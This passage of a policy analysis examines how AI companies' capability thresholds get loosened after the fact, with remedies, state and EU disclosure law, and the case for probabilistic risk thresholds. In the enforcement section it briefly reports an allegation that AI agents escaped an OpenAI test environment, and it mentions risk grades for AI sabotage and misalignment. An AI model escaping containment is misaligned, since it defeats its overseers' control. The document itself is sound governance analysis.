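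## How can a threshold be kept from being redefined after the fact?

Companies need some way to change their thresholds, because early versions contain mistakes. Anthropic's first autonomy threshold was a placeholder, and the WHO's 2009 rule for counting countries could have left the world at phase 4 even with outbreaks in every region. It is hard to allow such corrections without also letting a company loosen a threshold because one of its models is about to reach it.

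### When is a change legitimate?

Companies should honour a threshold even when a crossing seems harmless, thezvi argues, because staff in a hurry to release a model will find reasons not to count the crossing. An if-then commitment is useful because the company made it earlier, when no release was at stake. If the company drops the commitment whenever it looks silly, it will do only what it would have done without one. He thinks companies should "endure some actual costs" to avoid this.

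The main objection to fixing a threshold permanently is that people who can never loosen a rule won't write a strict one. Suppose a company thinks an uplift of about 10 percentage points is dangerous, but admits the right figure could be anywhere from 5 to 25. It could write 10 if it were able to correct the threshold later, but a permanent threshold of 10 risks years of needless safeguards, so the company will probably write 25. A model with an uplift of 15 points then gets no extra safeguards, even though the company suspects it is dangerous.

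Both arguments can be right, because one is about a company with a model at the threshold and the other is about a company drafting rules for models it hasn't built. Together they suggest four conditions for loosening a threshold:

- The company has learned something since it wrote the old text, such as a trial result or a flaw in a test.
- It publishes its reasons in enough detail for an outsider to dispute them.
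- No model is close to the threshold at the time.
- The company also publishes how its next models would have fared under the old wording.

The requirements for evidence and reasons allow honest corrections. The other two requirements address the rationalising that thezvi worries about. Three edits described earlier show how the test works.

| Edit | New evidence? | Reasons published? | No case pending? | Result under old wording published? |
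|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO phase criteria, April 2009 | Yes: studies of past pandemics, new drug stockpiles | Yes | Mostly: the WHO drafted them before anyone had identified swine flu, but H5N1 was infecting people | No |
| Anthropic's exemption for insiders, May 2025 | None cited | Yes | No: ASL-3 came into force that month | Not in the changelog |
| Anthropic's automated research threshold, July 2026 | None cited, only issues "that have come up in discussion" | Yes | No: METR thought the company might have crossed it a week later | No |

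An edit that fails the test may still improve the text, as the July edit did if the threshold is meant to detect runaway progress. But the company shouldn't benefit from the edit when it assesses its current model. It can adopt the new wording for later models and judge the current one by the old wording, much as a court judges a defendant by the law in force at the time of the act.

The condition about pending cases is the hardest to apply, because an AI company nearly always has another model in training. A strict reading would forbid every edit. A workable version needs a date the company has named in advance. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides one by asking companies that sign it to estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk tier their models have already reached. If a company expects to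 reach a tier in March, any loosening of that tier after, say, the previous September could count as an edit made while a case is pending. The company could give a falsely late date, but the bad estimate would then be on record.

Anthropic already has a similar rule for its roadmap of safety goals. It says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. Anthropic makes no such promise about its thresholds.

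### The incentive to edit

A company has a reason to edit a threshold if the edit would spare it something more expensive. Let *C* be the cost of the consequence, such as a delayed release or new security systems. Let *p* be the chance that an edit would spare the company that cost, and *E* the cost of editing, including bad press and lost trust. A company that considered only its own interest would edit when

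*p* × *C* > *E*

If a delay would cost $200 million and editing the threshold has a 50% chance of avoiding it, the expected saving is $100 million. The company edits the threshold if doing so costs less than that.

The company could also leave the wording alone and interpret ambiguous evidence in its own favour, which is the problem Williams and Freund describe in Anthropic's old policy. Slanting a determination this way has a cost, *D*, which includes objections from staff and the risk of exposure. If both routes are equally likely to work, the company will take the cheaper one, provided it costs less than the expected saving. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars.

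| Situation | Expected saving (*p* × *C*) | Cost of editing (*E*) | Cost of slanting (*D*) | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 30 | 60 | Edits the threshold |
| Edits become expensive | 100 | 150 | 60 | Slants the determination |
| Both become expensive | 100 | 150 | 150 | Accepts the consequence |
| The consequence becomes cheaper | 25 | 30 | 60 | Accepts the consequence |

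Making a threshold's wording harder to change can therefore shift the problem to the decision about whether the threshold has been met, where outsiders have less chance of seeing it. Real companies also have other motives. OpenAI rated Astra Critical and Anthropic declared its automated research threshold met, though each could have argued otherwise. The inequality describes the pressure on a company, which some will resist.

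There are eight main remedies, which act on different parts of the inequality.

| Remedy | What it does | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Public redlines and changelogs | Raises the cost of editing | Anthropic; signatories of the EU code must give EU officials a changelog, but need not publish it |
| Results under old and new wording | Raises the cost of editing | None of the three AI companies |
| Approval by a board or trust | Raises the cost of editing | Anthropic |
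| Delay before a change takes effect | Reduces the saving from an edit | The International Health Regulations |
| No changes while a determination is open | Reduces the saving from an edit | None of the three AI companies |
| Outside determination or review | Raises the cost of slanting | The famine scale described below; Anthropic in part |
| Earlier, milder tiers | Lowers the cost of each consequence | Google |
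| Uncoupling the label from action | Lowers the cost of the consequence | The WHO; Anthropic in part |

### Making an edit visible

The WHO's unexplained edit to its web page in 2009 shows why changelogs matter, because a harmless change ended up looking like a cover-up. Changelogs and redlines take little effort and discourage edits that a company would be embarrassed to explain. But they work only if the entries are informative and someone reads them. In its changelog for May 2026, Anthropic wrote that its new threshold for novel weapons better tracked the threat. When thezvi read the new text, he found that the threshold now covered only AI that substitutes for scarce experts, leaving out other ways a model might help. A better entry would state whether the change loosened the requirements for any model.

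Readers would learn more if, after editing a threshold, a company assessed its next few models against both the old and new wordings and published both results. In August 2026, for instance, Anthropic could have reported whether its rate of progress met the April wording of the automated research threshold as well as the July one. Readers could then have seen whether the edit changed the answer, and it would have looked harmless if it didn't. In 2009, Sandman similarly urged the WHO to admit that the outbreak met the old definition. Statistical agencies sometimes run old and new versions of a survey side by side. The US government did so with its monthly employment survey for about a year and a half before switching to the new version in 1994.

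Reporting results under both the old and new wordings of a threshold takes little extra work when both rely on the same evidence, as Anthropic's last two speed tests largely do. It is harder after a complete rewrite, or when the old test has become so easy that it no longer distinguishes between models. A company can also report the old result too vaguely to be of much use, as Anthropic did with "less than a factor of 2".

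If a board must approve a change, staff have to explain it to people who aren't trying to finish the model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. But the directors are also responsible for the company's finances and depend on management for much of their information. The trust is probably freer to refuse a change, but it only advises on policy changes.

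Anthropic could let the trust veto any edit that loosens a threshold, just as the trust can already veto the choice of outside reviewers. People would still argue about which edits loosen a threshold, and the officer who proposes changes to the policy also decides how to interpret it.

### Keeping an edit from helping the current model

A company has much less reason to edit a threshold under pressure if the change takes effect only after a delay. If it has to announce a looser threshold six months in advance and releases a model every two months, the old threshold still applies to its next two or three releases. The delay was much longer under the International Health Regulations, whose definition of a pandemic emergency took effect more than 15 months after countries adopted it. Anthropic requires no delay and has to publish a new version of its policy only by the day it takes effect.

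The delay should apply only to edits that loosen a threshold, because a company that discovers a new danger should act on it at once. It is sometimes impossible to tell whether an edit loosens a threshold, so unclear edits, like Anthropic's in April 2026, could be delayed by default. A company could still loosen its thresholds long before any model reached them, but that is less worrying because the company would not know which model would benefit.

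A freeze would forbid changes while a determination is open. For Google, a natural starting point would be when a model reaches an alert threshold. The alert threshold, which Google can currently move, and the definition of the CCL above it would then stay fixed until staff had finished their assessment. This works for a test of a single model, which has a beginning and an end, but it works badly for the automated research threshold, which also concerns a company's overall rate of progress. An assessment of that rate may never close, so the freeze might never end. A company could also delay opening a determination until it had finished editing the definition. Reporting results under both the old and new wordings avoids these problems and is probably the better choice where determinations have no clear start.

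### Letting outsiders judge

All the remedies above leave the company to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Outsiders can review that decision or make it themselves. Reviews can add useful information. METR's review of Anthropic's August report, for example, gave the public the figure of 1.97, even though redactions limited what METR could pass on.

Anthropic requires that neither the reviewing organisation nor the people who do the review have a financial interest in the company. Those people also may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. The reviewers shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for revenue. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report and to judge whether its redactions were reasonable.

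Review is compulsory only for reports on models past the automated research threshold, and Anthropic decides which models those are. If it wrongly places a model below the threshold, it avoids the review that might have corrected the mistake. The trust can still request a review, but thezvi notes that it hadn't done so for the August report.

Giving outsiders closer access to AI companies would help. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wants companies to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. An embedded evaluator might see a change to a threshold while staff were still drafting it and ask which model had prompted the change. But Anthropic adopted this arrangement voluntarily and could presumably end it.

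It also matters who picks and pays the judge. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let AI companies pay the evaluators who checked their models, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. The evaluators would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI objected that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

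His worry applies even if most auditors are strict. If each auditor has a one-in-five chance of being lenient, a company that can choose from five has about a 67% chance of finding at least one lenient auditor (1 − 0.8⁵). A regulator could prevent this by choosing the auditor. Williams and Freund also suggest that Anthropic could promise to work with new review organisations, which would give people a reason to set them up.

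Anthropic accepts that self-assessment isn't the best long-term arrangement. It writes in its policy that third parties should ultimately determine which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate.

### Making the threshold less costly to reach

A company has less reason to avoid a threshold if reaching it has smaller consequences, so one option is to replace a single demanding tier with several milder ones. In the invented example above, the company expected to save $100 million by avoiding one large consequence, and an edit cost $30 million. If the same safeguards were split into four equal steps, avoiding any one step would save only $25 million, which is less than the edit would cost.

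Anthropic writes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds below the one for automated research, with less demanding safeguards. Google has moved toward this with its tracked levels, while OpenAI removed its two lower tiers in 2025. The main weakness of adding tiers is that a company can rewrite them all at once. An edit that removed four steps would again cost $30 million and save $100 million. Extra tiers also make a scale harder to follow, which was one of the Fineberg reviewers' complaints about the WHO's phases.

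A further step is to stop tying the label to any required action, as the WHO did with its pandemic phases in 2013. Anthropic did something similar when it rewrote its framework in February 2026, which may have made it easier to declare the automated research threshold met that November.

Fully separating a capability label from its consequences defeats much of the purpose of a safety framework, which is to make safeguards follow from dangerous abilities. A compromise would be for the label to trigger only steps that are useful and easy for the company to take, such as notifying regulators, getting an outside review and publishing a plan. The company would decide on more demanding safeguards separately and have to defend that decision in public. It would have little to gain by avoiding the label, and outsiders would at least know when to start asking about safeguards.

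### The famine scale and the charge of 2025

Humanitarian agencies use a ranked scale that already has numeric criteria and an outside committee. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) ranks hunger in five phases. An area is in famine, the highest, if it meets three conditions:

- At least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished.
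- At least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

If analysts think that an area may have reached this level, a Famine Review Committee of independent specialists examines their evidence.

In August 2025 the IPC determined that there was famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. Israel's foreign ministry accused it of cutting the malnutrition threshold from 30% to 15% for this report alone, and of ignoring the criterion on deaths. The IPC replied that it had not changed its standards. The 30% threshold applies when health workers compare children's weight with their height. The 15% threshold, which was already in the IPC's published guidance, applies when they measure the circumference of the upper arm. That method needs only a tape and is often the only practical one in a war.

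The IPC's rules also let analysts classify a famine when they have clear evidence for two of the three conditions and can infer the third from other information. In Gaza, they inferred that deaths had reached the threshold, because they believed that many deaths went unrecorded.

The dated guidance showed that the accusation of a special rule for Gaza was wrong. A fairer criticism is that the two measures of malnutrition don't always agree. They identify partly different children, and the relationship between them varies between populations, so an area could meet one threshold and not the other. Inferring the number of deaths also requires judgment, however precise the criterion looks.

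The committee and the numbers didn't prevent the accusation, but they made it possible to check. An AI company could likewise publish its substitute tests, and the threshold score for each, before it needs them. If its main test for biological uplift became impractical, it could then switch to a cheaper one without choosing the threshold score after seeing the model. The comparison has limits, because the IPC doesn't cause the hunger it measures or profit from a low rating. But the governments and armed groups it reports on often have a strong interest in the result, which is a good reason for someone else to make the determination.

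### What the law requires when a framework changes

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has required large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which copies much of the Californian text, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by using the code of practice or in other ways.

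| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a change to the framework | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, if the change is "material" | Same | Record how and why it changed, with a version number and date |
| Who sees it | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office, unredacted, within five business days |
| Regular review | Every year | Every year | Every 12 months, or sooner if the framework may have become inadequate |
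| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | European Commission |

The New York penalties were originally ten times as high, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

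California and New York require a company to disclose a change, but they don't require it to delay the change, get anyone's approval or report results under the old wording. A company can also apply a new threshold for up to 30 days before the public learns of it. Anthropic's July edit would have met the disclosure requirement, since the company published the text and its reasons by the day the edit took effect.

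California's law may even encourage edits, because a company can avoid a fine for breaking its framework by loosening the framework first and then following it. The fine is also small. For a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, $1 million is about 17 hours of revenue, and for one with $50 billion it is about ten minutes.

California's SB 53 doesn't define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, so a company could treat an important edit as a clarification and publish no justification. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules under the RAISE Act, and it might use that power to supply a definition. New York also requires companies to describe their thresholds "in detail", which California does not. California still has to decide how much detail frameworks need, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026),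 a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. If the state requires very little, companies can write thresholds so loose that they never need to edit them.

These laws may also not cover the best-known thresholds. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, and Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. An edit to the policy may therefore not count as a change to the framework that California regulates. Publishing a false account of the edit could still be illegal, because SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time.

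An employee would be the most likely person to expose a false published reason for an edit, because they might know that the company had loosened a threshold because of a particular model. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General.

The EU code comes closer to the test for legitimate changes. Besides the changelog, signatories have to record any time they failed to follow their framework, and why. An official could compare those lapses with later edits to see whether a company had loosened a rule it had just broken, as Anthropic did with its testing schedule in 2024. But the code doesn't forbid such an edit, and the public has no general right to see what the AI Office receives.

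At the federal level, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start a month before they have standards to apply. Neither deadline concerns changes to thresholds, though an auditor with enough access could ask about such changes.

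Congress could also weaken the state rules. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic's leaked draft would have overridden some state laws on public disclosure, possibly including the 30-day rule. The company told lawmakers it would rewrite that part.

### Enforcement so far

No regulator appears to have penalised an AI company for changing a threshold. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to request information and recall models were due to begin only on 2 August 2026. New York's law isn't yet in force.

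California has acted against OpenAI, but over the attack on Hugging Face. The state opened a formal investigation in August 2026 and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

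The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not the penalty section of SB 53. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments were strictly controlled while it ignored or missed signs that AI agents had escaped the test environment. If a court agrees, other companies will have reason to make sure that what they publish about their safeguards is true, either by improving the safeguards or by promising less.

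## Should capability thresholds carry probabilities?

A company that reports only whether a model has crossed a threshold gives the same answer, "no", whether the chance of a crossing is 1% or 48%. Stating the probability would distinguish these cases. But people who want probabilities in safety frameworks may mean any of at least three kinds, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

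### Crossing, forecast and harm

The crossing probability is the chance that a model has already reached a threshold, given the evidence. The forecast probability is the chance that some model will reach it by a given date. The harm probability is the chance that serious harm follows once a model has reached it. These can differ widely for the same threshold. A company might be 90% sure that its model can help novices make a known weapon and 99% sure that next year's model will be able to, yet put the chance of anyone using either model in an attack that year at one in a thousand.

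METR judged the risk of harm separately from whether a threshold had been crossed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but also thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold".

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark forecast a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028, according to the financial news service Futu. Under the EU code, companies make a similar forecast by estimating when they will reach the next risk tier, though a date alone doesn't show how sure they are. The WHO's forecast of a "medium to high" chance of a pandemic at phase 4 had no date.

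Proposed risk thresholds limit the probability of harm. For example, a threshold might allow a yearly chance of no more than one in 100,000 that a model contributes to an attack killing 1,000 people. Checking whether a model meets a risk threshold requires estimating both the chance that it has already crossed a capability threshold and the chance of disaster if it has. If those chances are 48% and 1%, the chance of disaster by that route is about 0.5%.

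### Had Anthropic's pace doubled by October 2026?

METR's study of Anthropic shows what a crossing probability would add. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models around twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR added that it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), cited earlier as thezvi, labels this range a confidence interval ("CI"). But "would not be surprised" doesn't specify a confidence level, so the range could be one that should contain the true figure nine times in ten, or only two times in three.

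Whether the range is a 50%, 90% or 95% interval hardly affects this calculation, because 2 lies so near the middle of the range. If the range is symmetric on a log scale, so that an estimate of half the true figure counts as the same size of error as an estimate of double, its middle is the square root of 1.3 × 3, or 1.97. (METR also derived 1.97 from Anthropic's private August figures, but the match is a coincidence.) With a bell curve around that middle, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is 49% for a 50% interval and 48% for a 90% or 95% interval.

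Other assumptions matter much more. The table treats METR's range as a 90% interval except where it says otherwise.

| Assumption | Pace needed | Chance that Anthropic had reached it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall range, 1.3 to 3 | 2 | 48% |
| METR's benchmark estimate alone, 1.9 with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | 2 | 40% |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models included, 1.4, and the same spread as the overall range | 2 | 8% |
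| Overall range, but a fifth of the speedup had causes other than AI | 2.67 | 12% |

The last row follows from the wording of Anthropic's threshold, which requires progress to be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speedup, which leaves a fifth that would have happened anyway. If that share held when overall progress reached 2 times the earlier pace, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the earlier pace, and the threshold would be 2.4 times. Because the pace without AI rises along with the overall pace, progress would meet the threshold only at 2.67 times the earlier pace, which is double 1.33.

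On that reading, the threshold was probably not met on observed progress alone. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the same study that Anthropic had already crossed it. She works at METR but had no part in the study and had not seen the redacted evidence. She summarised the test as requiring progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and left out the separate comparison with what Anthropic would expect today. So people who agree on the data but use different baselines can put the odds that the threshold was met at about even or at one in eight.

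The 48% is the chance that one measure of the pace had doubled. The chance that Anthropic had met the whole threshold could be higher or lower, for three reasons. METR measured well-specified tasks, while the threshold covers capabilities in aggregate. The threshold also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, which can only lower the probability. But the threshold also counts an expected doubling, which Anthropic relied on in November, and this could raise the probability.

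In August, Anthropic publicly reported a significant speedup from AI, but "not yet" a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and it thought this more likely too high than too low. It added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". That sounds like a probability somewhere between 25% and 45% that the speedup had passed 2, though the reader has to guess. Publishing either number would have left the public much better informed than "not yet" did.

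### How sure does a company have to be?

A probability is only useful for a decision if someone also says what they would lose by being wrong. Suppose taking precautions means a loss of 1, in whatever unit, and missing a real threshold crossing means a loss of 10. A company that takes the precautions loses 1 whether or not the threshold has been crossed. One that doesn't has an expected loss of 10 × *p*, where *p* is the probability of a crossing. Taking precautions has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is above 10%.

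At a probability of 48%, taking no precautions has an expected loss of 4.8, nearly five times the cost of the precautions. Even the 12% estimate is high enough to justify them. Only the 8% estimate, which is based on all developers' models, is too low, and it uses a spread borrowed from elsewhere.

This assumes that precautions prevent the whole loss. If they prevent only half of it, acting is worthwhile only when the probability is above 20%. It also assumes that the company can't easily wait for better evidence, as Anthropic found when its laboratory trial in biology proved slow.

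We can also use the rule in reverse, to work out what a company's existing practice implies. A company that acts only when a crossing is more likely than not is treating a missed crossing as just twice as bad as the burden of the precautions. Few people who write about catastrophic risk would defend that ratio. When Anthropic shifted the burden of proof in 2026, it gave no probability for the old standard or the new one, but the change clearly raised the probability of a crossing needed for a threshold to count as met.

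The weak point in this calculation is the expected loss of 10, which is the probability of harm multiplied by its size, for instance a 1% chance of a loss of 1,000. Someone who puts the chance at 0.05% gets an expected loss of 0.5. That is less than the burden of the precautions, so they would not act even if they were certain of a crossing. Across the estimates of Anthropic's pace in the table above, the probability of a crossing varies by a factor of six. The disagreement about harm is harder, because serious people differ by far more than that over how likely disaster is once AI speeds up its own development.

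### Limits on risk instead of ability

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues made an early case for defining thresholds primarily in terms of risk, meaning the likelihood and impact of harm, as Raman and colleagues report. Capability is only a proxy for that risk. Two models with the same skill in biology would fall in the same capability tier, but they can pose very different risks if one has good filters and the other is free to download.

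Raman and colleagues accept part of this. In their 2025 recommendations, they ask developers to estimate the likelihood and severity of each intolerable outcome, and to leave a margin of safety because the estimates will be poor. They would also add qualitative judgments of impact. They point out that setting a capability threshold doesn't avoid the question of how much risk is tolerable. The company has already answered that question by choosing the threshold, but hasn't disclosed its answer.

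*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) bases a scoring system on a similar view. It rates the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs itself. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

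One group of criteria covers whether a company has set a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. Every company scored below 25% on this. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. OpenAI puts figures on severe harm, but that isn't enough because it doesn't state what chance of such harm it would accept.

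A tolerance would then have to connect to tests. In the scheme that Stelling and colleagues use, a company pairs a measurable sign of danger, such as a test score, with a measurable standard for its safeguards. Once a model shows that sign, its safeguards must meet the standard. The company also has to use risk modelling to show that a model whose safeguards meet the standard stays within the tolerance.

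The best argument for attaching probabilities to thresholds is that they make it obvious when a company loosens its limit. If it raises the limit from one in 100,000 a year to one in 10,000, everyone can see that it now accepts ten times as much risk. A company that limits itself to "acceptable" risk could make the same change without rewriting its limit.

The scores deserve some caution because one of the raters had helped to write the risk management scheme used as the yardstick. The raters also scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what the companies do, and checked whether a commitment was present more than whether it was good. A company could therefore improve its score by publishing a poorly supported number. The ratings also predate Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 and Google's version 3.1. Risk analysis had the lowest best-practice score of the four areas,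 at 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods for it may still be under development.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating probabilities with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables feeding into it. Analysts can fill in the tables from test results, crime figures or expert opinion, and the whole estimate updates when one entry changes.

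Suppose analysts build a small network to estimate the risk from phishing messages (fake emails that trick people into giving up passwords). They estimate a 60% chance that a new model can write convincing, personalised ones. If it can, there is a 50% chance that criminals will use it widely, which would raise a firm's yearly chance of a serious breach from 2% to 6%.

1. The chance of wide adoption is 60% × 50%, or 30%, so the firm's chance of a breach is 3.2% (30% × 6% plus 70% × 2%).
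2. Testers then run a trial that a capable model would pass 90% of the time and an incapable one 15% of the time. The model passes.
3. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is capable rises from 60% to 90%.
4. The chance of wide adoption rises to 45%, and the chance of a breach to 3.8%.

The trial result would have put the model over a risk threshold of 3.5%. The network also shows which uncertainties matter. If the analysts had put adoption at 80%, the final figure would have been 4.9%, so a better study of criminals might be more useful than another test of the model.

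Jackson and colleagues work through a real phishing case, splitting it into parts such as realistic content, personal targeting and automated infrastructure. They don't propose a level at which the risk becomes intolerable, but their review of company thresholds shows that some companies have come close to stating one. Magic, a small AI developer, set a cyber threshold for an attacker with a talented undergraduate's skills, three months and $1 million of computing power, but it describes the attacker's likelihood of breaking critical infrastructure only as "a substantial chance".

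### Numbers with no track record

Aviation regulators can set limits on the rate of fatal failures because they have a long record of flights and crashes. No such record exists for AI catastrophes. Three years of capable AI models without a catastrophe would only rule out, at 95% confidence, a yearly chance above 63%. Showing from experience alone that the yearly chance is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. Risk estimates for AI therefore have to come from models of how a catastrophe might unfold.

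Errors compound in such models. Suppose an estimate multiplies five quantities, such as the number of attackers and their chance of getting materials, and each could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, but the product could still be about 12 times too high or too low. A best estimate of one in 10,000 would then range from roughly one in 120,000 to one in 800. Raman and colleagues raise this objection themselves, writing that such estimates may "suggest a very broad plausible range" instead of a clear line.

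Cotra's reading of the METR study shows how much an estimate can depend on the model used. She reasons that if Anthropic's overall progress has doubled while its computing power grew as before, its methods must be improving two to three times as fast. Better methods come from both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two count equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so she ends up at perhaps ten. She calls the figure very uncertain, though it is close to the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's staff informally report. If labour counted for two thirds instead of half, the exponent would be 1.5 instead of 2, and four to nine would become about three to five.

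Experts also disagree about how much AI speeds up progress. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known AI safety researcher, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Anthropic put its own figure at 1.5 or more, and six weeks later METR estimated about 2. Access to the data doesn't settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remained uncertain. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) had already noted "significant disagreement" over what measurements of AI research ability imply.

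A number can also look more reliable than it is. A board that reads "0.8%" may assume that someone measured it. A company under pressure can also adjust a number as easily as a phrase, perhaps more easily. If its limit is one in 10,000 and its estimate comes out at two in 10,000, it can halve its estimate of the number of attackers to bring the risk down to the limit. No changelog would record this as a change to the threshold, because the threshold stays the same. A risk threshold therefore makes edits to the limit more visible but makes the determination easier to slant.

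These objections are strongest against harm probabilities and much weaker against forecasts. A forecast that a model will reach a given threshold by June can be checked in June. Suppose a company makes ten forecasts, each giving a 10% chance of a crossing, and five of the thresholds are crossed. If the forecasts were sound and independent, that would happen about once in 600 tries, so outsiders would have good reason to distrust the company's next one. Greenblatt's forecast was wrong, but it was specific enough for people to see that and for him to learn from it, which would not have been possible with a claim as vague as "AI may speed up research somewhat".

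One weakness of forecasts is that the company making one may also decide whether it came true, and can rewrite the threshold in the meantime, so a forecast should name the version of the threshold it refers to. Crossing probabilities fall in between. Later evidence often shows whether a model had an ability, but sometimes, as with Anthropic in July, people may never agree.

### What people hear in "very low"

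Companies that avoid numbers still have to describe likelihood in words, which readers interpret very differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who ran the office responsible, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

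Words may convey small chances less accurately than numbers do. European rules for medicines reserve "very rare" for side effects in fewer than one patient in 10,000. When researchers in Britain asked people what such labels meant, the typical answer for "very rare" was several per cent, more than a hundred times too high. Experiments with the wording of United Nations climate reports found that people took extreme terms to mean less extreme probabilities than intended, and understood the terms better when a numerical range appeared beside them.

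AI companies' statements are also unclear about probability. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to infer the probability Anthropic assigned to one of its predictions about powerful AI. Phrases like "we expect" suggested more than 50%, while "could" and "pretty well on track" suggested perhaps more than 25%.

The grades in Anthropic's Risk Reports are harder still to interpret. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risks from sabotage and from known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". For new weapons it wrote "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The summary gives no number or time period for these ratings. A reader might take "very low" to mean 1% a year, as in ordinary speech, or one in a million, as in a discussion of nuclear plants. The difference matters greatly because Anthropic uses "catastrophic"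 for harms as bad as threats to human existence, and a yearly chance of 1% adds up to nearly 10% over a decade.

The grades also don't show how much a risk has changed. In April Anthropic described the risk from its model Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the risk had risen but the grade hadn't changed. In August, according to Axios, the company raised its grade for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. That increase might have been twofold or a hundredfold, because an ordinal scale only ranks risks. Nobody has published where one grade ends and the next begins, either.

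Vague grades are also difficult to dispute. In May, METR found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its February conclusion on automated research. METR disputed the reasoning, objecting that a small staff survey was weak evidence about overall risk and that the argument overlooked how AI could speed up research well before automating it. If Anthropic had written "below one in 1,000 this year", METR could also have replied with a number, and readers could have seen whether the two were close.

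Anthropic is willing to use figures. In its February report, it explains that a model that raised the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half would do about half the expected harm of the catastrophe itself. Anthropic gives a number for the size of the effect but describes its likelihood in words, as "very unlikely" or "highly plausible", depending on how people use the model.

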